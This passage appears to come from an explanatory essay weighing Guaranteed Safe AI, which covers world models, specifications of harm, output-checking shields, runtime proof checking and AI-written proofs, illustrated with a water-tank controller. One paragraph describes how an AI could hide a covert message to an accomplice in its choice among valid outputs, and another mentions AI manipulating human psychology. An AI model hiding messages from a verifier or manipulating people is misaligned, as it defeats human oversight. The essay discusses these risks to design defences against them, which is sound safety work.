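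Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson therefore doesn't expect anyone to prove soon that a given DNA sequence is harmless to people. The starting conditions are also hard to record, since mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

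Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The tank's flow limits work the same way and require no data about individual water molecules or the tenants' plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by allowing every behaviour within some set. This works for the tenants because the pipes limit how much water they can draw, whatever they want. Nothing comparable limits what a reader can do with a chatbot's answer. A model that lets readers do anything is certainly an over-approximation, but almost no answer can be proved harmless in it.

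Narrower goals avoid part of the problem. The 2024 paper mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list without a model of the human body, but it would miss dangerous sequences not on the list. The paper also describes a system that limits the risk from any sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal.

Another reply is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, then in reality:

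```
P(the specification holds for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

The tank takes about 31.5 million steps per year. To justify the 1% for the flow limits in the tank's safety case, the engineer must show that ε is at most about three in ten billion, which means one violation per century on average. Showing this from observation alone with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of records without a violation, or one year of such records from 300 similar tanks. A regulator that physically limits the inflow would provide better evidence much sooner.

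Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, called the approach "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's reply and asked for a demonstration. He added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. That objection applies to an unconditional guarantee, but these guarantees hold only while the model is accurate, and a monitor can check some of the model's assumptions.

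Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that anyone can build an adequate model of an economy or an election.

### Is there a formula for harm?

Even with a perfect model, someone must define which outcomes are unacceptable. In Dickson's example, a genuine photograph misleads people because it is shown out of context, so whether it counts as misinformation depends on more than the image.

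Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague. They also warn about simpler measures that usually correlate with harm, because the correlation may no longer hold once a powerful system optimises for the measure. Their main alternative is a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. For instance, the company that maintains the tank can prohibit its language model agent from operating any valve, even though it cannot define "harmful advice".

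A specification for the whole system can also be easier to write than one for each part. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can define a collision between a car and another object.

These replies are most convincing when the dangerous outcome can be described physically, and much less convincing for manipulation. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. A conservative rule could keep the AI from talking to people at all, but this would also prevent much of its use. Ammann does not present the approach as a solution to every AI risk.

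### Can a proof cover a large model?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating its floating-point numbers as exact would make a proof easier but irrelevant to the real model.

Guaranteed Safe AI allows the verifier to check the model's outputs, as a shield does, instead of requiring a proof about its parameters. Checking outputs does not show what the model would do without the verifier. The check can also cover just a short period. In what Ammann calls the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller acts only as long as a simpler backup could still return the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only about two steps ahead, but someone must build a backup that works from every state the advanced controller may reach. The winning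 region of the tank's safety game is a set of states from which such a backup exists.

An output that passes the check can still contain a hidden message. If an AI may choose any of 1,024 valid delivery schedules, its choice can carry ten bits of information to an accomplice. Ammann therefore suggests also proving that a solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

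Some limits do not depend on size. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three. For example, a program could search through everything the system ever claims and stop if it finds the claim "this program never stops". If the system makes that claim, the program stops and the claim is false. A safe system therefore never makes it, and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work this out and say so, but the system cannot say so without making the claim false.

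This is a problem for a system that must answer every question a human can answer, but not for a valve controller or an AI that may decline to answer.

Dickson raises the more practical problem of how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The tank's owner could have a valid proof for one piece of software while the controller runs another. Dalrymple and colleagues propose tamper-detecting hardware, while Ammann lists the problem as an open research question. Until there is a better answer, the safety case needs evidence from inspections.

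### Checking proofs while a system runs

In 2026 Gopinath proposed that systems check proofs during operation, before each change takes effect. Every component would have its own specification, recorded state and step counter. When an AI agent proposed a change, a local copy of the Lean proof checker would check evidence that the change obeys the component's rules. If the change involved several components, the component above them would check that they all agree and that their joint conditions hold.

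Gopinath proves that if every component and every connection meets its own obligations, the whole hierarchy satisfies the top-level specification. Lean has checked this proof. No distributed version exists yet. The next step would be a prototype with one parent and two children.

One of Gopinath's examples shows how a correct check can still surprise a supervisor. Two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor signs only totals up to 5. The first agent spends 2. The supervisor signs this and lets the second agent act alone, and the second agent spends 6. The system accepts the total of 8 because it is within the budget, although the supervisor would have refused to sign it.

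Gopinath writes that a checked step does not supply a legitimate specification, show that its assumptions about the environment are true, or replace the wider argument that the system is safe to operate. Nor does it guarantee progress, because one component can block every joint step. Gopinath recommends a monitor that classifies each assumption as "established", "violated" or "unknown". If nobody has calibrated the tank's gauge for three years, the assumption that it is accurate is "unknown", even if no reading has looked wrong.

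### What cheap proofs change

The work of writing proofs used to be a strong argument against this approach, but AI has removed much of that work, and not only for compiled code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude, whereas a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude wrote and verified programs for 98.1% of the problems in a benchmark, excluding those with contradictory premises. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents produced a Lean proof of the theorem in less than two weeks.

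Fermat's theorem is long to prove but easy to state: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anthropic could compare the agents' version of this statement with the standard one in Lean's mathematical library. Most software has no standard statement to compare with. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can verify it, someone must decide whether memory can run out, which operations other programs can interrupt, and whether items must leave in the order they arrived.

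AI can help write these statements, but the results vary. On the benchmark, 98.8% of Claude's specifications were arguably valid. In a study of graduate-level mathematics that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people need to review carefully.

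In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help enough with models of the physical world. The recent results confirm the first prediction but provide little evidence about the second, because they concern mathematics and software.

Proofs that take little effort can still strengthen a safety case, because they let an engineer try more cautious models. Suppose the engineer recomputes the tank's shield for a maximum inflow of 3 litres per second instead of 2, which leaves the learner slightly less freedom. If this reduces the chance that the flow limits fail within a year from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk falls from 1.9% to 1.0%. The new proof takes almost no effort, but the engineer still needs evidence about the water supply to justify the 0.1%.
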